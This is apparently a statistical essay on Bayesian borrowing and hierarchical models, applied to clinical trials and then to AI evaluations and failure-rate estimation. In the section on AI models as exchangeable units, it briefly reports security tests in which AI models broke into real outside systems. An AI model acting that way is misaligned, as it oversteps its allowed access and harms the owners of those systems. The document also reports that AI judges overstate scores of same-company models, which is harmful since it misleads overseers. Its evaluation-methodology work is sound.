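A moderate disagreement of this kind arose in the phase 3 trial of REBYOTA, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeated *Clostridioides difficile* infections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2022. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) cites the trial as an example of borrowing, because its main analysis included data from an earlier phase 2 trial. In phase 3, 71.2% of treated patients and 62.4% of placebo patients stayed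 free of infection, a difference of 8.8 points. Placebo patients had done worse in the earlier trial, and the model combining both trials estimated the rates at 70.6% and 57.5%, a difference of 13.1 points, with a 99.1% probability that the treatment was better. About a third of the estimated benefit came from combining the trials, entirely because this lowered the estimated placebo rate. The lower rate is a correction if the phase 3 placebo group did well by chance, but a bias if its patients were different from those in phase 2, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

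### Can borrowing raise power at all?

Regulators traditionally require a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%, whatever the true control rate. In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, Kert Viele, a statistician at the Bayesian trial design firm Berry Consultants, accepts recent papers showing that borrowing cannot raise power under this rule, but he disputes the rule. He asks the reader to choose an operation for a patient who belongs to one of two types that no one can tell apart. One operation kills 2.5% of patients of either type, and the other kills 1.0% of the first type and 2.6% of the second. A rule based only on the worst case would select the first operation, but that operation is safer only if more than 94% of patients belong to the second type.

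The same reasoning applies to the table. If the true control rate varies around 20% as the history predicts, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, full borrowing has an average false-positive rate of exactly 2.5%, because the low rates when the old and new control rates agree offset the high rates when they don't. For a drug that adds 15 points, average power is 83%, compared with 66% without borrowing. This gain depends on the new trial being exchangeable with the old ones. An analyst who doubts that has no reason to trust the average and should look at the worst plausible row instead.

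### Exchangeable-or-not models for basket trials

A basket trial gives one drug to patients with different diseases that share a feature, such as a mutation. Each disease is a unit, often with only ten or twenty patients, so the case for partial pooling is strong. But the drug may fail in one disease for biological reasons, and an ordinary hierarchical model would pull that disease's estimated response rate up towards the others.

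In 2015 Neuenschwander and colleagues extended the robust prior so that every unit in a trial can leave the common population. For disease j,

θⱼ ~ normal(μ, τ²) with probability wⱼ, and θⱼ ~ normal(mⱼ, sⱼ²) with probability 1 − wⱼ

The first distribution is shared, and the diseases that belong to it determine its μ and τ. The second is a weak prior for a single disease. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) notes that the analyst fixes the prior weights, but the data update them for each unit.

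A trial of vemurafenib, a drug that blocks a mutated protein found in several cancers, shows why this matters. In the results, published in 2015, eight of 19 patients with lung cancer responded, but none of the 10 with colorectal cancer who took the drug alone did. This illustration uses beta(8, 12), with a mean of 40%, for the shared population, beta(1, 1) for the separate prior, and a starting weight of one half for each disease.

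- Colorectal cancer: the probability of no responses in ten patients is 0.018 under the shared population and 0.091 under the separate prior. The weight on the shared population falls to 0.16.
- Its estimated response rate is 0.16 × 27% + 0.84 × 8% = 11%, whereas full exchangeability would give 27%.
- Lung cancer: eight responses in 19 patients raise the weight on the shared population to 0.72.

The starting weights matter here as much as they did for outlying plants, because ten patients provide limited evidence. With a starting weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the estimate for colorectal cancer would be 20%.

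### What regulators ask of borrowed data

The FDA published its draft guidance on 12 January 2026. It describes what the agency expects to see from drug companies when a trial's main conclusion relies on Bayesian methods. The FDA labels the draft "not for implementation", and no final version had appeared by early December. The guidance is also non-binding, so a sponsor may propose another approach.

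The FDA wants a strong justification for borrowing, including why a trial without it would not be feasible. The sponsor should decide how to find and select past studies before searching for them, and should include evidence against the drug. The agency prefers data on individual patients, because they allow adjustment for differences between the groups. It also asks whether the old and new studies match in their patients, treatments, outcomes and methods of measurement, how recent the data are, and whether medical care has changed since. These questions are largely similar to Pocock's list, although the FDA does not require the old and new studies to have the same investigators.

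Sponsors should then discount the old data, report the effective sample size of those data, and simulate the trial under plausible degrees of conflict between old and new data. In the guidance's example of a drug already tested in adults, the undiscounted adult results could meet the usual standard of success before any child enrolled. The FDA allows sponsors to choose among power priors, mixtures, hierarchical models and other methods, but notes that a fixed discount may perform worse than one that responds to the data. It also advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a trial borrows, because that rate assumes the drug has no effect, while the borrowed data may suggest it does.

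That leaves open how much extra risk of a false positive is acceptable. Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, says that sponsors and the FDA negotiate this case by case, and worries whether different sponsors will face the same requirements. Commenters also questioned the emphasis on recent data. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics asked the agency to confirm that there is no rigid age cut-off, so that older data remain usable if they still reflect current practice.

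The European Medicines Agency is at an earlier stage. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists the loss of false-positive control under borrowing as an open problem. The agency plans to release a draft reflection paper in September 2027 and a final one in June 2028.

### Pocock's conditions and tests of earlier AI models

Developers test each new AI model partly by counting failures, such as harmful answers or unsafe actions, and they usually have similar counts for its predecessors. Each of Pocock's conditions has a counterpart in these tests.

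| Pocock's condition | Counterpart for an earlier AI model | Does the earlier record usually meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment | Same trained system, instructions, tools and safeguards | No |
| Recent study, same entry rules | Recent test, with tasks selected in the same way | Only if the testers have kept the same test |
| Same evaluation | Same scoring rules and number of attempts per task | Often not, but testers can rescore saved outputs |
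| Similar patients | Same mix and difficulty of tasks | Yes, if they reuse a fixed set of tasks |
| Same organisation | Same testers and testing software | Often, within one developer |
| No other reason to expect a difference | No known change that should affect the failure rate | No |

The answer on "same treatment" assumes that the analyst wants to use the earlier AI model's failure rate as a prior for the new one. In a clinical trial, the control treatment stays the same and only the patients change. The new AI model corresponds to the new drug, even if its tasks are the same as before, so using its predecessor's record is closer to judging a new drug by an older drug's results. That requires a stronger assumption than borrowing placebo patients does. The last condition fails for a related reason, because developers train a new AI model to behave differently from the earlier one.

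If the analyst only wants to know whether the new AI model fails more often than the old one, the old model is a true control, and its past results can meet the first condition. But borrowing those results is often unnecessary, because testers who still have access to the old model can rerun it on the same tasks with the same tools and scoring. This gives them concurrent controls, for which a clinical trial would have to recruit patients.

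The limit on the prior's effective sample size still applies. Suppose five earlier AI models have failure rates around 1%, known exactly, and the logits of those rates have a standard deviation of 1. Even if the new model were exchangeable with them, their records would provide only as much information as about 84 attempts on the new model. Running a few hundred attempts on it would provide more, without relying on the two conditions that its predecessors don't meet.

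## Hierarchical and item-response models of AI evaluations, 2025 and 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them. It produces data on several levels because an AI model can attempt hundreds of tasks, each many times, and other AI models can attempt the same tasks. Attempts nest within tasks and tasks nest within benchmarks, while AI models cut across both levels. Tasks and AI models are both units with their own rates, and an analyst can partially pool either or both. Most of this work counts successes instead of failures, which makes no difference to the mathematics when both are common.

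### A fixed benchmark or a population of questions

*Beyond the Singular*, a paper on repeated attempts, describes a benchmark as a two-level model. The AI model under test has its own chance of answering each question correctly, and these chances come from a population. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) notes that asking each question only once gives a score with a large variance. With m and v again the mean and variance of the population, a tester who asks n questions k times each gets an average score with a variance of

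v/n + [m(1 − m) − v]/(nk)

The term v/n reflects chance in which questions the benchmark contains. The rest reflects chance in the answers, and only this second part shrinks with more attempts per question.

Whether v/n belongs in the interval depends on which kind of accuracy the tester wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February as report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions that could have been in it. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so v/n drops out.

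Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, an AI model answers 70% correctly on average, and v is 0.16. The table gives the margin on either side of the score for a 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 |

Testers commonly estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. With one attempt per question, this gives a margin of 6.4 points, which is right for generalized accuracy but twice as wide as necessary for benchmark accuracy. Two AI models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed benchmark even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak.

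Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, regressions that treat some effects, such as the difficulty of each question, as draws from a fitted population. They tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to direct averaging, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, and evaluators can use the fitted model to check them in some ways.

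A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST describes two sets of tasks on which a group of AI models scored about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the answers to each question were fairly consistent, but the questions differed more in difficulty. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, the pattern was reversed. If v, the variance between questions, were 0.12 for the tables and 0.06 for the arguments, raising the number of attempts per question from one to ten would cut the variance of the generalized score by 13% for the tables and 52% for the arguments. A tester should therefore spend more of the budget on new questions for the tables and on repeated attempts for the arguments.

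### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a framework and software package for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, introduce it with three examples. The simplest takes one AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two domains, coding and reasoning. For domain j, with nⱼ questions,

correct answersⱼ ~ binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), with ln[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] ~ normal(M, σ²)

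This is the logistic-normal population from earlier sections, with domains as the units. The hyperprior for σ is half-normal with a scale of 0.1, which is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. M is the sum of a normal(0, 1) quantity and a smaller random adjustment.

The AI model answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The posterior mean is 47% for coding, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval from 83% to 85%. A simple average over all the questions would be 78%, because there are five times as many reasoning questions. The overall score from HiBayES is roughly two-thirds, midway between the domains and about the same as the average of the two domain scores.

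The HiBayES intervals are almost exactly the same as conventional 95% intervals (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors), which run from 44.2% to 49.8% for coding and from 83.1% to 84.9% for reasoning. Each domain has more than a thousand questions, so partial pooling has little to correct. Luettgau and colleagues write that conventional error bars are much narrower than the HiBayES intervals and could lead to overconfidence, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval.

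A posterior distribution is useful near a safety threshold because it gives the probability that a model's true rate exceeds the threshold. Luettgau and colleagues ask how a developer should treat scores of 24.9% and 25.1% when the threshold for concern is 25%. Suppose an AI model solves 13 of 50 tasks, or 26%. With a flat prior, the probability that its true rate exceeds 25% is only about 60%. The developer can decide how high that probability must be before acting, instead of treating 26% as a clear breach.

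### Fewer than 20 attempts

Pooling should matter more when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional methods need about 20 to 30 data points per group, and that hierarchical models remain stable with fewer. Such small samples are increasingly common because a single attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars.

The usual interval fails here. If an AI model succeeds once in ten attempts, the interval runs from −9% to 29%. If it succeeds every time, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. The table compares four methods for ten successes in ten attempts.

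| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson interval, a conventional method for small samples | 72% to 100% |
| Flat prior | 72% to 100% |
| Beta(0.2, 0.2) population of tasks | 86% to 100% |

The Wilson interval avoids the absurd result without a prior, but partial pooling also uses information from other tasks. A beta(0.2, 0.2) population describes tasks that an AI model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so ten successes on a task are good evidence that the model nearly always solves it.

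Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 multi-step tasks for AI agents that use tools. Each AI model had about ten attempts per task at a given setting. They estimated that a beta-binomial model would predict new data more accurately than a plain binomial one. The dataset has few attempts per task but 11,650 in total, so it doesn't show how the method performs when the whole evaluation is small. They also report no simulations of how often the intervals contain the true rate.

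In a small evaluation, the hyperprior can strongly affect the estimates. Suppose an AI model gets 5 of 10 coding questions and 8 of 10 reasoning questions right. With the hyperprior for σ from the first example, a normal approximation gives estimates of about 63% for both, less than one percentage point apart. The full data gave 47% and 84%, a gap of 1.8 on the log-odds scale. The hyperprior makes a gap that large very unlikely, and twenty answers are too few to outweigh it.

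Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two AI models' performance as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule also works badly with few data. With flat priors, a model that solves 7 of 10 tasks has an interval from 39% to 89%, and one that solves 500 of 1,000 has an interval from 47% to 53%. The two count as equivalent under the rule, although the data are also consistent with a difference of more than 30 points. To claim equivalence, a tester should estimate the difference and show that it is probably too small to matter.

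### Ability and difficulty

HiBayES groups tasks by domain or difficulty level. An item-response model instead estimates the difficulty of each task from the results of all the AI models that attempted it. Psychologists developed these models for examinations, where the respondents are students and the items are questions. For an AI model with ability A and a task with difficulty d,

ln[p/(1 − p)] = s(A − d)

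The slope s, also called the discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In a Rasch model, the simplest version, every task has the same slope. With s = 1, an AI model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher.

The scale for ability and difficulty has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slope. To give an ability score meaning outside the test, an analyst has to relate it to some other measure.

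### Human completion time as a covariate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ties ability to the time a task takes a skilled person. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of the tasks that it solves half the time. In October, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. Their baseline is a version that METR had also tested:

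ln[p/(1 − p)] = A − s log₂ t

where t is the human time. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. If s were 0.6, for example, an AI model with a one-hour horizon would solve 23% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes.

The baseline assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f, which can rise at different rates but never falls. Their fuller item-response version also allows each task to be harder or easier than its length suggests:

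difficulty = f(log₂ t) + effect of the task family + effect of the task

The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks. The model treats both kinds of effect as draws from normal populations, so it partially pools the difficulties. An estimate for a task with few attempts shrinks towards the curve instead of towards the average of all tasks. As with plants of different ages, only the unexplained part of each difficulty needs to be exchangeable.

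Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts by one AI model at one task carry less information than the same number of independent attempts. If attempts were independent given the baseline's fitted probabilities, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. They therefore used a beta-binomial distribution with a correlation ρ between attempts. Under this distribution, n attempts are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, so if ρ were 0.5, six attempts would count as about 1.7.

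The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were therefore hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less added ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To test the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models had lower average error than the baseline under all twelve combinations of four error measures and three task weightings. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All three fitted curves were almost the same for the strongest AI models,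 so the correction changes the estimates for the GPT-4 generation much more than those for recent AI models.

They also found that the estimated abilities, after rescaling, reproduce METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of time horizons in the strict sense. Under either reading, the relation between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen beyond the longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours, and only results on longer tasks would show whether it does.

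### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and few AI models take all of them, so their raw scores are hard to combine. An item-response model can join two benchmarks through an AI model that took both. Treat each benchmark as a single item with a slope of 1, and take three AI models with these scores:

| AI model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not tested |
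| Y | 73% | 27% |
| Z | Not tested | 50% |

On the log-odds scale, Y's ability is one unit above the difficulty of benchmark 1 and one unit below that of benchmark 2, so the benchmarks are two units apart. X's ability equals the difficulty of benchmark 1 and Z's equals that of benchmark 2, so Z is two units above X. The predicted score is 88% for Z on benchmark 1 and 12% for X on benchmark 2.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks into one measure. Nguyen and Fithian contrast it with the time horizon. The index can include benchmarks even if nobody has measured how long their tasks take humans, but its units are harder to interpret.

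In the example, only Y links the two benchmarks. If Y's developer had trained it on material resembling benchmark 1, the calculation would exaggerate both the gap between the benchmarks and the gap between X and Z. Testing more AI models on both benchmarks would reduce the effect of one odd result, but it would not help if a single ability could not describe performance on both.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) uses several finer abilities and tests how well estimates from one benchmark predict answers on another. Across 41 AI models, the average AUC for each of six ordered pairs of benchmarks was between 0.77 and 0.86. AUC is the probability that a question the AI model answers correctly has a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The benchmarks all appear to be sets of mathematics problems, and predicting answers in another field, such as computer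 security, would be a much harder test.

### Why more tasks do not always help

An AI agent consists of an AI model and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, published in October, asked how far a leaderboard's ranking depends on each. They analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. For one benchmark, their statistical model is

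ln[p/(1 − p)] = constant + task + AI model + scaffold + (task × AI model) + (task × scaffold) + (AI model × scaffold)

Each term after the constant is a draw from a normal population with its own variance, called a variance component. The terms in brackets are interactions. A large AI model × scaffold component, for instance, means some AI models do unusually well with particular scaffolds.

With n tasks and a scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of AI models is

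R = V(AI model) / [V(AI model) + V(task × AI model)/n + V(AI model × scaffold)/a + 3.29/(na)]

where V is a variance component and 3.29, or π²/3, is the variance of the remaining chance variation on the log-odds scale. R has the same form as the shrinkage weight v/(v + m/T) for a plant, with real differences on top and real differences plus noise below. The main effects of tasks and scaffolds drop out because a hard task or a poor scaffold lowers every AI model's log-odds equally.

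Increasing n removes only the terms that are divided by n. Suppose the three components in the formula all equal 1.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per AI model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.78 |

For the same number of runs, doubling the number of scaffolds helps far more than doubling the number of tasks. The number of past trials similarly limited historical controls.

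In the real data, the reliability of rankings of AI models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks. Unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing with 300 tasks. Rankings of complete systems, each a pairing of an AI model with a scaffold, had reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99, because differences due to scaffolds then count as real differences. An analyst who pools failure rates must therefore first decide whether the unit is the AI model or the complete system. For a safety assessment of a product, the complete system is usually the better choice, since that is what people will use.

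The scaffold components are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same AI models. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. With so few scaffolds, the prior on the variance must considerably influence the results, as it did for small fleets of plants. The general advice to vary the scaffold is sound, but the exact reliability estimates are less trustworthy.

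Spreading a fixed number of tasks over several benchmarks also helps when ranking AI models on varied work. Hardy and colleagues projected a reliability of 0.75 with nine benchmarks and 0.44 with one. They estimated that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost about $8,100, while the full set of runs cost more than $47,000.

They then compared their estimates with four outside benchmarks, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for simple average scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven AI models, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

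### Five laboratory tasks in a randomised trial

Partial pooling can also apply to an AI model's effect on its users. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks for five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

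Only four people with AI models and five without completed all three, for a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial's planners had expected completion rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few completions, the main comparison could not distinguish a substantial benefit from substantial harm to performance.

Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks after seeing the results. The model has a skill level for each participant, and a difficulty and an effect of AI assistance for each task. It treats the five effects as draws from a common population, which pulls their estimates towards each other. The pooled risk ratio for completing the core tasks was 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

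Pooling thus moved the estimate from slightly harmful to somewhat helpful. The results for growing cells probably had a large influence on the estimate, because about 95 people succeeded at that task (69% of the participants with AI models and 55% of those without). The shift is reasonable if AI assistance has similar effects on different laboratory tasks. However, participants' chat records showed that AI models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, which gives reason to doubt that the effects are exchangeable.

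The model also predicts a risk ratio of 1.42 for a new task of the same general kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues say this probably rules out more than a 2.62-fold increase for a typical task. That upper limit depends on how much the effect varies between tasks, and five tasks provide little information about this variation, just as a handful of plants provided little about the spread of failure rates. The limit should therefore come with results for several hyperpriors before anyone uses it in a risk assessment. The limit also applies to AI models from mid-2025.

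### Rare harmful failures

These statistical models work best when each task produces both successes and failures. A rare harmful failure, such as an AI agent deleting a user's files, may never occur in testing. The likelihood then keeps rising as the estimated chance of failure approaches zero, so an item-response model has no finite best estimate of the task's difficulty without a prior.

Priors that suit accuracy scores can give poor estimates of rare failure rates. In the first HiBayES example, the hyperprior for M is centred on a rate of 50%. If an analyst used the same priors for harmful failures and saw none in 500 attempts, the posterior would peak at a failure rate of about 0.8%, equivalent to four failures in 500. A flat prior on the rate would give a posterior mean of 0.2%. Neither estimate helps much to distinguish a true rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

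Adding more AI models helps less than one would expect from the total number of attempts. Suppose 20 AI models each make 500 attempts without a harmful failure. If they all had the same failure rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be about 0.03%. Now suppose one AI model in 20 has a failure rate of 5% and the others never fail. A sample of 20 would include no failure-prone models 36% of the time, so the clean record is compatible with this population. The expected failure rate of the next AI model would then be 0.25%, about eight times the pooled limit. Even if the 20 are a fair sample, the data are consistent with up to 14% of the population being failure-prone.

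Pooling rare failures with common ones would supply more events, as growing cells did in the biology trial, but the analyst would have to assume that an AI model's rate of ordinary mistakes helps predict its rate of harmful actions. Item-response models raise a similar problem because they assume that greater ability raises the chance of success on every task. Greater ability could make a harmful action less likely, through fewer mistakes, or more likely, through more ways to cause damage. If no AI model in the data has taken the action, the analyst cannot tell which effect is larger.

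## Whether AI models or developers are exchangeable units

Like plants, AI models seldom have enough serious failures to support separate estimates. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for security tests in which its AI models had broken into real outside systems, and found seven such runs. One model accounted for four of them, and three other models accounted for one each.

AI models also have a lot in common. Most large language models use variants of one architecture, learn from overlapping collections of text and go through similar further training. Testers often run them on the same tasks with the same software.

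Exchangeability depends on what the analyst can learn from the labels, and an AI model's label usually includes its developer's name. If versions from one developer resemble each other, swapping labels between developers changes what the analyst should expect. American reactors also came from only four manufacturers, but each plant has its own operators, maintenance and site, whereas two versions of an AI model may share data, methods and staff.

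### Thirteen AI models from four developers

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study from the games company Roblox, measured how strongly AI models from the same developer resemble each other. It tested 13 models from four families, each family from a different developer. Each model attempted each of 84 game-development tasks 16 times.

| Family | AI models | Average pass rate | Range within the family |
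|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 51.2% | 50.6% to 51.6% |
| Claude | 3 | 49.6% | 45.5% to 51.7% |
| GPT | 5 | 42.8% | 40.0% to 47.3% |
| GLM | 2 | 39.8% | 36.7% to 42.9% |

They fitted an item-response model in which each AI model's ability has a part shared by its family and a part of its own. About 79% of the spread in ability was between family averages (95% interval 71% to 87%), and the rest was between versions within a family. The same division of the raw pass rates gives 72%.

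Building families into a statistical model could create such a pattern, so Turkel and colleagues refitted the data without a family level. The share hardly changed, at 76%. When they shuffled the family labels at random, the share fell to 25%, with an interval from 3% to 59%.

When 13 units fall at random into four groups, the group averages differ by chance, and these differences account for an average of (4 − 1)/(13 − 1), or 25%, of the variance. The right baseline is therefore 25% rather than zero. The observed share is far above this, and only about one random shuffle in 500 would match it.

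The exact figure depends on which AI models were tested. All 13 were recent, and including a version from three years earlier would have widened its family's range and lowered the share. Turkel and colleagues also chose sampling settings, such as the amount of randomness in the output, separately for each family, so the settings could account for some of the difference between families. The tasks cover one kind of work in one game engine.

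Units with a common origin are not always alike, so an analyst has to measure how strongly they cluster. The 84 tasks take place in 11 shared game worlds, and Turkel and colleagues checked whether tasks from the same world had similar pass rates. The correlation was zero to three decimal places.

### The effective number of AI models

The formula that Nguyen and Fithian used for repeated attempts also works for families of AI models. Survey statisticians call its denominator the design effect. If N AI models fall into families of average size k, and ρ is the correlation between AI models in the same family, then

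design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

effective number = N / (design effect)

Here k = 13/4 = 3.25. If the correlation within families is close to the 79% share,

design effect = 1 + 2.25 × 0.79 = 2.78

effective number = 13 / 2.78 = 4.7

The 13 AI models would carry about as much information about the population's average ability as five independent models. This approximation treats the families as equally large and equally correlated. A simple average over families of three, three, five and two models gives 4.2 instead.

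Testing more versions from the same four developers would hardly raise the effective number of AI models. With ten versions from each, it would be 4.9, and it can never exceed 4/0.79, or 5.1. Thirteen AI models from 13 unrelated developers would have an effective number of 13.

The correlation is also much less certain than the interval from 71% to 87% suggests. That interval describes the spread among these 13 AI models, but any estimate of how strongly versions from the same developer resemble each other in general is based on only four developers. A conventional calculation that treats the 13 abilities as known exactly gives a range for the correlation from about 0.3, which corresponds to an effective number of eight, to 0.98, which corresponds to four.

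### Errors that developers share

AI models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared AI models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

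| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of AI models from the same company agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more than the company on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every accurate model "wrong" in the same way. Even so, an analyst cannot assume that models fail independently just because different companies trained them.

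*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. It concludes that consulting all three models is only marginally better than consulting one. By the design-effect formula, three forecasters with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

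That conclusion may be too strong. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error, even if they have little in common. Suppose every event has a true chance of 30%, and two forecasters misjudge it independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.84. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the humans and the models faced questions that were equally hard to predict.

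Turkel and colleagues also found large differences between AI models on individual tasks. Their five leading models, from the Claude and Gemini families, had overall pass rates within 1.1 points of each other. Of the 84 tasks, 27 were usually solved by all five models and 58 by at least one. In simulations with five identical models, the typical figures were 37 and 47. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by only 0.1 points overall, but they clearly differed on 17 individual tasks, with each doing better on about half of them.

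Partial pooling relies on AI models having similar failure rates. It also assumes that their failure counts are independent once those rates are known, which is false if the AI models fail on the same tasks. For example, one unusually deceptive task in a test will raise every AI model's count. An item-response model corrects part of this problem by giving each task its own difficulty, but it cannot account for tasks missing from the test. If 20 AI models pass the same 500 safety prompts, they may still all fail on a prompt that nobody included.

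Shared errors can also distort failure counts when an AI model does the scoring. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of AI models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. A judge that makes the same mistake as the AI model under test will mark it as correct. If a judge shared 40% of an AI model's mistakes, a true failure rate of 10% would appear as 6%.

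### Versions within developers

A three-level model can represent resemblance within families. For version j from developer i, with xᵢⱼ failures in nᵢⱼ attempts,

xᵢⱼ ~ binomial(nᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ), with ln[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] ~ normal(δᵢ, ω²)

δᵢ ~ normal(μ, τ²)

Versions vary around their developer's average δᵢ with standard deviation ω, and developers vary around the population average μ with standard deviation τ. The correlation between two versions from one developer is τ²/(τ² + ω²). Versions need only be exchangeable with other versions from the same developer, and developers need only be exchangeable with each other.

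Suppose the log-odds of failure have a total variance of 1 across AI models, with 0.79 between developers and 0.21 within them. There are 13 AI models, grouped into families of the same sizes as in OpenGameEval. Their failure rates are known exactly and centred on 1%. One developer has three versions whose failure rates average 0.3%. The table compares predictions for new AI models.

| New AI model | Statistical model | Median failure rate | Middle 90% |
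|---|---|---|---|
| From the developer with low rates | Two-level | 1.0% | 0.18% to 5.3% |
| From the developer with low rates | Three-level | 0.33% | 0.14% to 0.78% |
| From a developer with no record | Two-level | 1.0% | 0.18% to 5.3% |
| From a developer with no record | Three-level | 1.0% | 0.16% to 5.8% |

The two-level model makes the same prediction for any new AI model because it contains no information about developers. Adding the third level makes the prediction much narrower for a known developer and slightly wider for an unknown one.

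These figures treat τ and ω as known, but the analyst has to estimate both. The 13 AI models provide nine independent comparisons within families, which is modest evidence about ω, and only three between families. Even if the four developers' averages were known exactly, a 95% interval for τ would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times their observed standard deviation. With a fifth developer, it would still run from 0.60 to 2.9 times.

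The hyperprior on τ therefore largely determines the prediction for a new developer, as it did for a new plant in a small fleet. The next table gives the 95th percentile for a new unit's odds of failure, as a multiple of the median, if the known log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.

| Units with exactly known rates | Hyperprior uniform in the spread | Hyperprior proportional to 1/spread² |
|---|---|---|
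| 4 developers | 54 | 7.9 |
| 13 AI models, wrongly treated as independent | 7.0 | 5.8 |

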